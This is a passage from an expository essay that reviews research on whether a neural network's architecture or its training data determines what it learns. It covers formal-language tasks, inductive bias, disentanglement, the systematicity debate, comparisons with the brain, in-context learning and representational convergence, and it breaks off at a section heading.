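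The steps have to be very reliable, though. If each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the final answer for a string of 500 symbols is no better than a coin toss. With a 0.01% chance of error per step, it is right about 95% of the time.

### Tests on tasks that need different kinds of memory

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) tested this by training 20,910 small models on 15 tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks tasks by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them. Parity is at the lowest level, where a fixed number of internal states is enough. Reversing a string of any length requires a *stack*, a pile in which only the top item is accessible, so the last letter added is the first to come off. Repeating a string in its original order requires something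 like a tape, which the machine can read at any position.

They tested plain recurrent networks, recurrent networks with an added stack or tape, transformers and LSTMs (recurrent networks with a more elaborate internal memory). The models trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and then faced strings of 41 to 500. These are some of the results, each for the best of ten random starts and several settings:

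| Task | Recurrent | LSTM | With stack | With tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52.0% |
| Reverse a string | 62.0% | 60.9% | 100% | 100% | 62.3% |
| Repeat a string | 50.3% | 57.6% | 52.8% | 100% | 52.8% |
| Add binary numbers | 50.3% | 55.5% | 52.7% | 100% | 54.3% |
| Sort symbols | 27.9% | 99.3% | 78.1% | 70.7% | 91.9% |

Guessing would give 50% on the first four tasks and 20% on sorting. Each recurrent design mostly solved the tasks that its memory suited and failed on those higher in the hierarchy. Some designs that failed could fit the training strings perfectly, but more training data didn't help them with longer strings. The transformer's results fit the hierarchy poorly. It failed on parity, which is at the lowest level, but did well on sorting, which is at a higher level even though it requires little more than counting the occurrences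 of each symbol.

Delétang and colleagues also looked inside some of the successful networks. On the parity task, the recurrent network's internal states formed four clusters, rather than the two it needed, because it also tracked whether the number of 0s was even. On the reversal task, the network with a stack had learned to put the letters on the stack and then take them off. This is better evidence that a network has learned the rule than its score alone.

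They suspect the transformers failed because of how those models encode position. A transformer attaches a code to each symbol to mark its place, and these models never saw the code for a 150th place in training because no training string was that long. On the reversal task, activity in the first layer looked similar for strings of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different for strings of 150. In 2024 Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin gave a further explanation for the failure on tasks like parity. They proved that when a transformer's output depends on every symbol of a long string, its weights are at an isolated point in the space of possible weights, so a small change to them ruins the result. Training that adjusts the weights in small steps is unlikely to reach such a point.

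Delétang and colleagues admit that suitable weights may exist even for the tasks the models failed. In the main tests, they didn't feed a model's output back to it, so the transformers couldn't write intermediate steps. The results therefore show a weakness of transformers that answer in a single pass, but are weaker evidence about systems that write out their reasoning. A system that can run code could count the 1s with a one-line program.

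Other designs that carry a running summary forward can have the same limit. In 2024 Merrill, Jackson Petty and Sabharwal proved that common *state-space models*, a family that includes Mamba, are confined to the same shallow circuits as transformers. These models' updates are simple enough to compute in parallel, which makes training fast but rules out general state tracking.

### What a network is likely to learn

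Usually a design allows many rules that fit the data, and the question is which one training will produce. Bayes' rule describes an ideal learner's choice. For a hypothesis $h$ and data $D$,

$$P(h \mid D) \propto P(D \mid h)\,P(h).$$

The left side, the *posterior*, is the probability of the hypothesis given the data. The *likelihood*, $P(D \mid h)$, measures how well the hypothesis predicts the data, and the *prior*, $P(h)$, is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. Training a network doesn't literally carry out this calculation, but we can think of the prior as a mathematical version of inductive bias, that is, how readily a given design, trained in a given way, arrives at each rule.

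Gary Marcus gave a simple example in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. A network receives a binary number and has to output the same number, but every training example is even and therefore ends in 0. With four digits, two rules fit all the examples:

- Copy all four digits.
- Copy the first three digits and write 0 at the end.

Given 1011, the first rule outputs 1011 and the second outputs 1010. Both rules give every training example a likelihood of 1, so the ratio of their posteriors equals the ratio of their priors. Adding more even examples doesn't change that ratio.

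In a fully connected network, training changes each weight in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from. The last input unit is always at 0 during training, so its outgoing weights never change from their random starting values. Meanwhile, the last output unit learns to produce 0 whatever the other digits are, so the network follows the second rule. A network that uses one set of weights at every position, as a convolutional network does, learns to copy from the first three digits and applies the same weights to the last one, so it follows the first rule. The two networks have the same examples and objective but learn different rules because of their designs. Neither bias is right in general, since sharing weights across positions also made the convolutional network perform worse on pictures with shuffled pixels.

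*How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes an experiment by Ahuja and others, who trained language models on English sentences in which the subject always stood right next to its verb. Such sentences fit both the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun before it, so the training data did not distinguish between them. After "the key to the cabinets", the first rule requires "is" and the second "are". The models had never encountered a sentence like this, but they preferred "is", as people do.

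This depends on the training objective as well as the layers. Ahuja and colleagues found that training on next-word prediction consistently led to the human-like rule, while several other objectives often did not. The prior in Bayes' rule therefore has to reflect the objective and the training procedure as well as the architecture.

Ordinary text contains sentences that distinguish the two rules, and a few of them can overturn even a strong bias. Suppose a learner starts out favouring the nearest-noun rule by 99 to 1, and each rule allows for errors in 1% of sentences. A sentence such as "the key to the cabinets is here" is 99 times as likely under the subject rule, so it makes the odds even. A second such sentence makes them 99 to 1 in favour of the subject rule. But a learner whose design gives the subject rule a prior probability of zero could never adopt it, because zero multiplied by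 any likelihood is zero.

Futrell and Mahowald draw a similar distinction between a hard restriction, which removes hypotheses, and a soft bias, which only makes some of them less likely. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition have argued that children must be born with hard restrictions on which grammars they can consider, because what they hear fits far too many. Large networks can learn general patterns even when they are flexible enough to memorise their examples. Statisticians used to expect such models to learn nothing general, so they advised restricting them. As researchers make a network bigger, its errors on new examples often fall, then rise, and then fall again once it is more than large enough to memorise its training set. Futrell and Mahowald attribute this to a soft preference for simple functions, which probably comes largely from the training procedure.

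The distinction also weakens an objection to taking language models seriously. A network that can represent every pattern will still learn some far more easily than others, and which ones it learns from ordinary text is informative. Some critics argue instead that because networks can approximate anything, we can learn nothing about language from a network's success with it. They compare networks to the epicycles with which Ptolemy could fit any planetary motion around a stationary Earth.

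### Why the data can't identify their own causes

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a stronger result about what data leave undetermined. Suppose a few independent factors, such as an object's size and brightness, generate every picture. A representation is *disentangled* if each of its parts tracks one factor, so changing only the object's size changes only one part. Many researchers hoped that networks could learn such representations from unlabelled pictures.

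Take two factors $z_1$ and $z_2$ that vary independently, each following the same standard bell curve. Now define two new factors:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

These also follow the standard bell curve and are independent of each other. Anyone who knows $u_1$ and $u_2$ can work out $z_1$ and $z_2$, so a process that starts from the new factors can produce exactly the same pictures in the same proportions. If the real factors are size and brightness, the new factors are a mixture of both and the difference between them. Both sets explain the pictures equally well, but a representation that disentangles one set entangles the other. No one can tell which set is right from unlabelled pictures alone, even with an infinite number of them.

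The theorem extends this beyond bell curves to any two or more independent factors with a probability density. Infinitely many one-to-one transformations $f$ leave the distribution unchanged but mix the factors completely, meaning that $\partial f_i/\partial z_j \neq 0$ almost everywhere for every $i$ and $j$, so changing any one old factor changes all the new ones. A learner can therefore recover the original factors only if it makes assumptions about which explanations to prefer and the data satisfy those assumptions.

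Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with the same convolutional architecture throughout. How well a model separated the factors seemed to depend more on its random starting weights and the strength of the method's added penalty than on the method itself. Some models separated them well, but the researchers couldn't find a reliable way to identify those models without labels.

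Good representations are still possible under the theorem. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have a structure that leads some models to the right factors. The theorem also concerns separate pictures. In a video, an object may get bigger while its brightness stays the same, which gives a learner some evidence that size and brightness vary separately. Both representations in the example hold the same information, so either can support correct answers. Locatello and colleagues found no sign that disentangled representations let models learn later tasks from fewer examples.

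The result therefore counts against the claim that a learned representation comes from the data alone. When several representations fit the data equally well, something else has to determine which one a model learns. That can be the architecture, but it can also be the training procedure or a few labels.

### The dispute over systematicity

The oldest version of the case against networks concerns how they combine what they know. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the networks of their day couldn't explain what they called the *systematicity* of thought. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

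1. Certain abilities come together. Anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can understand "Mary saw John".
2. A system that builds thoughts out of symbols has this property automatically. It represents the first sentence by combining a relation with two names, as in $S(j, m)$, and the same parts and rule also give $S(m, j)$.
3. A network could represent each sentence as a single pattern of activity in which no part stands for John. Nothing in its design would then guarantee that it could represent the second sentence.
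4. So symbolic systems explain systematicity and networks do not. At best, networks describe how a brain implements a symbolic system.

The argument is compatible with a network behaving systematically. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates this with a language of four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A mind could store these as a list and use all of them correctly. But if every mind that speaks the language has all four sentences, the list doesn't explain why none has only three.

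Paul Smolensky, one of the leading defenders of networks, accepted that systematicity comes free with symbols and takes ingenuity with networks. He proposed a design that would supply it. Each word has a list of numbers, and so does each role in a sentence, and the network represents "John saw Mary" as

$$\text{John}\otimes\text{seer} + \text{Mary}\otimes\text{seen},$$

where ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. Swapping the names gives the other sentence. Smolensky's answer thus agrees with Fodor and Pylyshyn that a network needs the right architecture.

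The second step of the argument has a weak point. Someone could build a symbolic system with a rule that John can only be the one who sees, and it would understand the sentence in which he sees but not the one in which he is seen. Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge this but reply that such a rule is an extra complication that would need a reason. The advantage of symbols then depends on which systems are simplest. That is a claim about inductive bias, and training might be able to give an ordinary network the same bias.

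In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tried to do this with a standard transformer. They used an invented language in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations on them. For example, "dax" might mean a red disc and "dax blicket" three red discs. A learner who also sees that "fep blicket" means three blue discs and "kiki" means one green disc should conclude that "kiki blicket" means three green discs.

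An ordinary training set would teach the network one such language. Lake and Baroni instead gave it a long series of short lessons, each with a new, randomly generated grammar. Each lesson contained a few worked examples and a question, which required the network to combine a word shown only on its own with the operations in the other examples. Because the meanings kept changing, the network could do well only by learning to work them out from the examples, not by memorising them. This approach is called *meta-learning*. The network's weights stayed fixed during the final test.

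Twenty-five people took the same test, in which they studied 14 examples and answered 10 questions. They got 80.7% of the answers exactly right. The best run of the network got every answer right when it always gave its most probable answer, and 82.4% right when Lake and Baroni sampled from its range of answers. On answers longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%.

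The network also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people, such as translating each word as a single disc, but this is weak evidence that it worked like a human mind, because Lake and Baroni had deliberately included such mistakes in its training at about the human rate. Their comparison with other networks is more informative. A transformer trained without the changing lessons predicted people's answers much less well, and so did one whose lessons only required copying, so the training made the difference among these transformers. Lake and Baroni still give some credit to features of the transformer that Fodor and Pylyshyn didn't foresee, such as attention. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* also reports that meta-learning enabled a network to handle new combinations of colours and animals.

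### How far the new skill extends

Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 new questions in the same language and tested the most systematic version of Lake and Baroni's network on each, using every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none.

They examined one question closely. Here "green" stands for the colour that appears only on its own in the examples, and "red" for another colour. The question is then equivalent to "red surround green after green thrice". "Surround" puts red on both sides of green, "thrice" repeats green three times, and "after" swaps the two results, so the answer is three greens followed by red, green, red. The network got this right for 46% of the assignments, or 64% when the examples came in shuffled order. Accuracy should not depend on which colour "green" stands for, but with the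 examples in their original order it was 62% when that colour was actually green and 16% when it was yellow.

Goodale and Mascarenhas call this a very minor variation on a question that Lake and Baroni had used and the network had answered correctly, in which every disc was "green". The difference is bigger than it looks, because the answer to the earlier question is six discs of the same colour, so their order could not be wrong. This makes the network's later failure less surprising and its earlier success less impressive.

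The network's limits closely matched its training. Every operation in its training produced between two and eight discs. It could learn a new word meaning "repeat three times" but not "repeat nine times", or even "repeat once". When the worked examples in a test question followed a rule outside that range, the network couldn't even copy an answer already contained in them. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new versions without operations that produced exactly four discs. These versions could handle shorter and longer outputs, but not outputs of four discs.

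Nobody has given people these extra questions, so we don't know whether people would do better on all of them. But it would be surprising if someone who understood "repeat three times" and "repeat five times" could not understand "repeat four times". The meta-learning seems to have given the network a real but narrow bias towards systematic rules.

The critics don't fully agree about what would answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that a training method which reliably produced systematic networks would contradict them, but that a single systematic network would not, because they never denied that a network could implement systematic abilities. Goodale and Mascarenhas ask for something more, a theory that explains why systematic minds are the only kind we find. They think that matching human behaviour, however closely, wouldn't provide one.

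The first standard is fairer to learned systems. If training reliably led networks of many designs to systematic rules, the training would explain why they were systematic, much as the even numbers and the unchanging weights explain why Marcus's network always ends its answers in 0. But Lake and Baroni's network doesn't meet even this standard, because changing the lengths of its training examples was enough to make it fail.

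### Failures once blamed on design

Many confident claims about what networks can't learn have turned out to be wrong. Futrell and Mahowald collect several from linguistics. In 2011 Robert Berwick and colleagues doubted that recurrent networks could be much more powerful than a *bigram model*, which predicts each word only from the word before it. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the word before the verb is "cabinet", so a bigram model has no basis for predicting "are" rather than "is". In a standard set of such sentences, GPT-2 gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one every time the subject was plural and 79% of the time when it was singular. People asked to supply the verb get about 85% right. GPT-2 is not a recurrent network, but researchers found the beginnings of this ability in recurrent networks in 2016.

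In 2015 Martin Everaert and colleagues claimed that statistical methods could not distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" without certain built-in formal structures. Later studies found that language models without such structures do learn how a question word relates to a distant gap in its sentence. Researchers still disagree about more complicated patterns, and most of the evidence comes from English. But the general claim is untenable, because current models such as ChatGPT and Claude produce what Futrell and Mahowald describe as seemingly endless amounts of highly fluent and grammatical text.

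Delétang and colleagues suggested that their results might imply hard limits on what larger transformers and more data could achieve, and this suggestion has held up better. The theorems about shallow circuits still apply to a transformer that answers in one pass, whatever its size and training data. Leading systems get round the limit by writing out intermediate steps or running code. Whether this counts as a change of design depends on whether "design" means the network's layers or the whole system. The layers may be the same, but the system now has an external memory and can take as many steps as it needs.

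The failed predictions are evidence against the idea that a network needs built-in grammar. They don't show that design is unimportant, because the networks that proved the sceptics wrong often had new designs. In 2011, one of the best recurrent networks produced phrases such as "consistent street forests". GPT-2 later improved on it using the transformer design, as well as far more data and computing power.

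For the newest models, outsiders usually can't tell which of these changes mattered. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it left the model's architecture and size out of the technical report, and leading laboratories have seldom published full designs since. Even a perfect score could not have settled the bet Marcus offered on GPT-4, because nobody outside the company could check whether its architecture was basically the same as GPT-3's.

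## Experiments that change the data and the design one at a time

Researchers who train their own networks can vary the layers and the data separately, but these networks are usually much smaller than commercial models. The results depend on how widely the researchers vary each factor and what they measure, which is why some of these experiments seem to contradict each other.

### Texture and shape

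In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks recognise objects by outline or by texture. They used pictures that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another, like the cat with an elephant's skin described earlier. When people named one of the two objects, they named the one that matched the outline 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on the roughly one million labelled photographs in ImageNet, did so 22% of the time.

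Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the network's design caused its reliance on texture, which seemed likely because a convolutional network's early layers process small patches of a picture. They kept the layers and changed the photographs, using a program to repaint every training picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This preserved the outlines but made texture useless as a clue. After training on these pictures, ResNet-50 went by the outline 81% of the time. The design could therefore represent shape, but training on ordinary photographs had not required it.

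They also changed the design, testing a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and not how the patches fitted together. Its top five guesses included the right label for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 93% for ResNet-50. When both networks were trained on repainted pictures and tested on new repainted pictures, it scored 10% and ResNet-50 scored 79%. A network that can hardly use shape therefore does fairly well on ImageNet, because texture is often enough to identify the object.

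Katherine Hermann, Ting Chen and Simon Kornblith traced part of the preference for texture to a routine step in training. Engineers often train on a random crop of each photograph, enlarged to full size, and a small crop may show plenty of fur but no outline. In 2020 Hermann and colleagues reported that networks classified pictures by outline most of the time if they were trained on larger crops and on pictures with added blur, noise and colour changes. Changing the architecture or training objective had a much smaller effect. With the usual crops, every design they tried still classified pictures more often by texture than by outline. But the researchers could often identify an object's shape from a network's internal activity even when the network classified the object by texture, so some of these networks represented shape without using it to classify.

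The preference has weakened in larger models. In 2023, researchers at Google reported that a vision transformer with 22 billion weights went by the outline 87% of the time. It was far larger than ResNet-50 and was trained on billions of pictures, so this result doesn't separate the effect of size from that of data.

### Matching networks to the brain

Other researchers compare a network's whole representation with brain activity. They show the same pictures to a network and to a person in a scanner, then fit a linear formula that predicts the activity at each point in the brain from the activity of the network's units. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity on new pictures.

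In 2024 Colin Conwell and colleagues used this kind of score to measure how well 224 existing networks predicted activity in the part of the human visual system that responds to objects. They compared groups of networks that differed mainly in one respect. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted the activity almost equally well, and so did networks with very different training objectives. The choice of training pictures made the largest and most consistent difference.

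Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024) came to the opposite conclusion in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*. They tested 32 vision networks for 15 effects known from psychology and neuroscience, and judged that architecture had a stronger influence than training images or training method.

The two groups measured different things. People find a shape more similar to its left-right mirror image than to its upside-down one. Rajesh and colleagues tested for this effect by comparing distances between the activity patterns that the pictures produced across a whole layer, without fitting anything. Conwell and colleagues fitted formulas that predict the brain from a layer's units. If only 50 of a layer's 2,000 units treated left-right mirror images alike, a fitted formula could give those 50 units large weights and predict the brain well, while the distances across all 2,000 units would hardly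 show the effect. Conwell and colleagues suspected that their fitted formulas were too flexible, because networks with clearly different representations got similar scores.

Rajesh and colleagues' overall score also penalised networks more heavily when they showed an effect in the opposite direction from people. If people score 0.1 on an effect, networks that score 0.3 and −0.1 are equally far from them, but the second gets a larger penalty because it reverses the effect.

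They also varied design more widely than data, comparing 14 networks from several families but only three kinds of training pictures (objects, scenes and faces). As with the rectangles, a factor seems to matter more when it varies more within the sample. Some of their results show a clear effect of data. People easily notice when the eyes and mouth are upside down in an upright face, but often miss it when the whole face is inverted. Only networks trained on faces showed this "Thatcher effect". Other results depended on both factors. Weber's law says that people judge a change in size or brightness relative to what was there before. Vision transformers followed this law when trained on scenes or faces, but not when trained on ImageNet.

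Both groups relied mainly on networks that other people had trained, often by different methods. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) avoided this by training more than 600 networks themselves. They varied the layers, the size and the number of training pictures, from one per category to the full collections. They then compared the networks with recordings from primates' visual areas and with primates' choices in recognition tasks.

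With few pictures, design mattered a great deal. Older convolutional designs matched the brain fairly well even before training, while vision transformers started lower and needed more pictures before they improved. Most of the difference disappeared with more data. The kind of picture still mattered. A large collection of scenes gave a poorer match than its size predicted, and training on handwritten digits hardly helped. The study fits the earlier suggestion that the result depends on the data once a design is able to learn from them.

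But neither more data nor a larger network seems likely to produce a complete match. For the neural recordings, Gokce and Schrimpf fitted the curve

$$S = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16},$$

where $S$ is the score as a share of the maximum and $C$ is the amount of training computation in fixed units. However large $C$ becomes, the score stays below 0.48. The corresponding curve for behaviour approaches 1, but so slowly that halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computation.

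Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained versions of one type of vision transformer from scratch without labels. For the largest version, the average correlation with human brain scans rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after. Among four smaller versions, with 21 million to 1.1 billion weights, the correlation after training varied only from 0.096 to 0.107. They also trained identical networks on ten million pictures of either everyday scenes, cells under a microscope, or land seen from satellites, and report that the type of picture also affected the match. However, all their networks were transformers, so size was the only aspect of design they tested.

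### Do untrained networks match the brain better?

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Several studies have found that networks with random weights match V1 as well as trained ones do. Leutenegger (2026) reported in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* that an untrained convolutional network scored 0.053 for alignment with V1, while a trained one with the same layers scored 0.022. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment Across Biologically Plausible Learning* (2026) describes the match falling during training. If these results were right, a convolutional design would by itself give a rough model of early vision, and training would make that model worse.

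Leutenegger's score came from *representational similarity analysis*. For every pair of pictures, a researcher calculates how different the network's two responses are, and does the same for the brain's. The score is high if the network and the brain rank the pairs in a similar order. The researcher doesn't have to fit a formula, but does have to decide how to process the measurements before comparing them.

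Leutenegger has since withdrawn his main claim because it depended on such a decision. V1 responds to every picture with partly the same pattern, which is stronger for pictures with more contrast. If a researcher doesn't subtract this shared pattern, the measure mostly reflects how strongly each picture drives the brain rather than which features V1 distinguishes. The untrained network's measurements happened to depend even more on overall response strength.

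*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (Leutenegger, 2026) repeated the comparison in 28 ways. Five clearly favoured the untrained network, nine clearly favoured the trained one and 14 favoured neither. In a second dataset, with scans of eight people, none of the 28 favoured the untrained network under the usual processing. When the shared pattern was left in, the untrained network led by 0.116 and was ahead in all eight people. When the effect of overall strength was removed, the difference was −0.009. A fitted formula also put the trained network ahead in both datasets.

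Even the trained network's lead is weak evidence of what it learned, because a simple model that used only each picture's brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any of the networks. In a later visual area that responds to objects, the trained network scored higher in all 36 combinations of settings, although only 20 of these differences were clearly above zero.

### Learning from examples in a prompt

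A language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, as Lake and Baroni's network did with invented words. In 2022 Stephanie Chan and colleagues investigated what causes this ability, called *in-context learning*.

Chan and colleagues trained networks on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters, followed by a ninth for the network to label. In some sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times among the eight, so a network could label it either from those examples or from what it had learned earlier in training. To find out which method a network used, they tested it on unfamiliar characters with newly assigned labels, which it could label correctly only by using the examples in the sequence.

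Transformers learned in context when characters came in bursts and there were many different ones, most of them rare. With a small set of characters, transformers tended to memorise the labels instead. Ordinary text resembles the first kind of data. For example, a surname may be rare in the language but appear a dozen times in one news article. Recurrent networks with the same number of layers and a similar number of weights did not learn in context from the same data. Chan and colleagues concluded that in-context learning required both the right data and a transformer.

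The conclusion about data has held up better than the one about transformers. Ivan Lee and colleagues later tested 13 designs, including recurrent and convolutional networks, on a range of simple artificial tasks. Every design could learn in context under some conditions, and several occasionally did better than transformers, but they differed greatly in how many examples they needed and how reliable they were. In 2024 William Tong and Cengiz Pehlevan found that even plain fully connected networks could match transformers on some simple tasks with the same amount of computation. So the earlier recurrent networks' failure showed that their design made in-context learning harder to acquire, but didn't rule it out.

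Aaditya Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that transformers trained on this kind of data often learned in context at first, then lost the ability as they came to rely on labels stored in their weights. The same architecture and data can therefore produce either behaviour, depending on when training stops.

### Two ways to add on a circle

The transformer that learned addition modulo 113 placed the numbers around a circle and added their angles. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues called this the "clock" method and found that a small change in the network's design led it to learn a different method. They used addition modulo 59 and controlled the network's *attention*, the mechanism that sets how much a transformer draws on each part of its input. At one setting attention worked as usual, and at the other the network had to give every part equal attention.

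With equal attention, the layer can only average the two numbers' positions on the circle. The result is the point halfway between them. If $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are their angles, this point is

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2},\ \sin\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\right).$$

The part in the large brackets gives the midpoint's direction from the centre, which depends on the sum. For example, the midpoints for 2 + 6 and 3 + 5 both lie in the direction of 4. The sum of 30 and 37 is 67, which also leaves a remainder of 8, but its midpoint lies in the opposite direction. So the midpoints of all pairs with the same answer fall on one line through the centre. Later layers only have to identify the line, not which side of the centre the midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues called this the "pizza" method because it divides the disc into slices.

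In the pizza method, the scores for possible answers depend on the difference between the two numbers as well as their sum, whereas in the clock method they depend only on the sum. The difference matters in the pizza method because the midpoint is close to the centre when the two numbers are almost opposite each other. Its direction is then hard to read, and the network has to rely on circles that arrange the numbers differently. Zhong and colleagues used this contrast to show that networks with equal attention used the pizza method and networks with ordinary attention usually used the clock method. They also found that a network's width and its random starting weights could change the method, and that some networks ran several methods side by side.

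In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that the two methods are versions of one more general procedure, which they found in both transformers and fully connected networks. The procedure resembles finding a number below 15 from its remainders. If dividing by 3 leaves 2 and dividing by 5 leaves 3, the number must be 8, although neither remainder is enough by itself. Similarly, each group of units in the networks approximately narrows down the answer, and the groups together identify it. If McCracken and colleagues are right, the two methods are weaker evidence than they first appear that design determines what a network learns from fixed data.

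Both descriptions can be accurate. The design changed how one layer combines two numbers, but it may not have changed what kind of rule the whole network follows. On either description, the network has learned a general rule for addition.

### How to measure whether two networks are alike

For large networks, nobody can work out the algorithms by hand in this way, so researchers compare representations statistically. One common measure is *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA. Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables of two networks' activity, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, after subtracting each column's average. The simplest version is

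$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert},$$

where $\lVert M\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries in $M$. The score runs from 0 to 1 and compares how the two networks arrange all the inputs overall.

Another measure, *mutual nearest neighbours*, depends only on which inputs each network represents as close together. For each input, it compares the $k$ inputs that each network represents as most similar to it. The score is the share of these neighbours that the two networks have in common, averaged over all inputs.

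The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose each network has a single unit, which responds to six words like this:

| | cat | dog | horse | car | bus | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 21 | 23 |
| Network B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 23 | 21 |

With one unit each, CKA is just the square of the correlation between the two rows. After subtracting the average, the products of corresponding numbers add up to 601.3 and the squares in each row add up to 609.3, so

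$$\text{CKA} = \left(\frac{601.3}{609.3}\right)^2 \approx 0.97.$$

By this measure, the networks are almost identical. But each word has a different nearest neighbour in the two networks. For example, the nearest neighbour of "cat" is "dog" in Network A and "horse" in Network B. The score for mutual nearest neighbours with $k = 1$ is therefore 0. With $k = 2$ it is 1, because each word's two nearest neighbours in both networks are the other members of its group. Both networks separate animals from vehicles, but they arrange the words within each group differently.

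### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, after Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of ideal forms. They gave three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find a good representation, and networks tend to learn simple solutions.

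Huh and colleagues went further than Betker, who claimed that different designs trained on the same data end up alike. They expected a network trained on photographs and one trained on text to converge as well, because photographs and text represent the same world. If they are right, neither a network's design nor its particular data would matter much in the end, provided that both were good enough.

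Huh and colleagues' best-known test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision network processed the pictures, various language models processed the captions, and the researchers compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two models. Better language models agreed more closely with the vision network. The highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and chance gives 0.01, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong agreement. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues had seen only "a very weak trend" when they measured agreement with CKA.

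In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that size alone can make networks look more alike. CKA doesn't fall to zero for unrelated representations. For pure noise with $n$ inputs and $d$ units in each network, it is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,000 inputs, this gives 0.09 for networks with 100 units and 0.8 for networks with 4,000. Depth can also raise the reported similarity, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks allow more comparisons, so a high score by chance is more likely.

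To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, then repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. They counted as real agreement only the part of the original score above what shuffling could produce. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for CKA and similar measures of overall arrangement, but remained for mutual nearest neighbours. They proposed an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks' representations converge on which things are close to each other but not on the distances between them.

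*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) questioned whether the agreement is only local. Unlike mutual nearest neighbours, CKA covers the whole arrangement and depends on exact distances. To separate these two properties, the researchers found the shortest set of links joining all the items in each representation, then checked which links the two networks shared. This measure covers the whole arrangement but ignores the lengths of the shared links. After the same correction, agreement on the links remained and generally grew as models improved. Agreement on both links and neighbours weakened as the researchers required distances to match more exactly.

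A larger test suggests that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the original 1,024 items but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections. With ten neighbours per item, agreement between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pictures and captions to 0.008 among 15 million. The lower score is still thousands of times the chance level. But agreement between two vision networks stayed high in larger collections, so a larger collection doesn't sharply lower the score for every pair of models.

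The toy networks above show how this can happen. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car picture may be the only other vehicle, and it will be the same for both networks. In a large one, the vision network's nearest neighbour may be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Agreement stayed roughly stable when Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, but this measures only whether the networks agree on broad categories. They also found that the improvement in agreement with better language models levelled off among recent ones.

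They think this also explains the "Aristotelian" result. Among 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours already cover a broad category, so the local agreement that survived the correction may not be very local. Networks trained on pictures and on text seem to learn some of the same structure, but the evidence for a single shared representation is weak.

The amount of data affects how closely models agree. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models agreed more closely with other text-processing networks about common words than about rare ones. They attribute the difference to statistical noise, which shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a word that appears four times as often should have about half the noise. They think the networks share a record of which attributes go with which objects, and that each network adds its own errors, some from a lack of data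 and others from its design and training.

### Untrained language models that look alike

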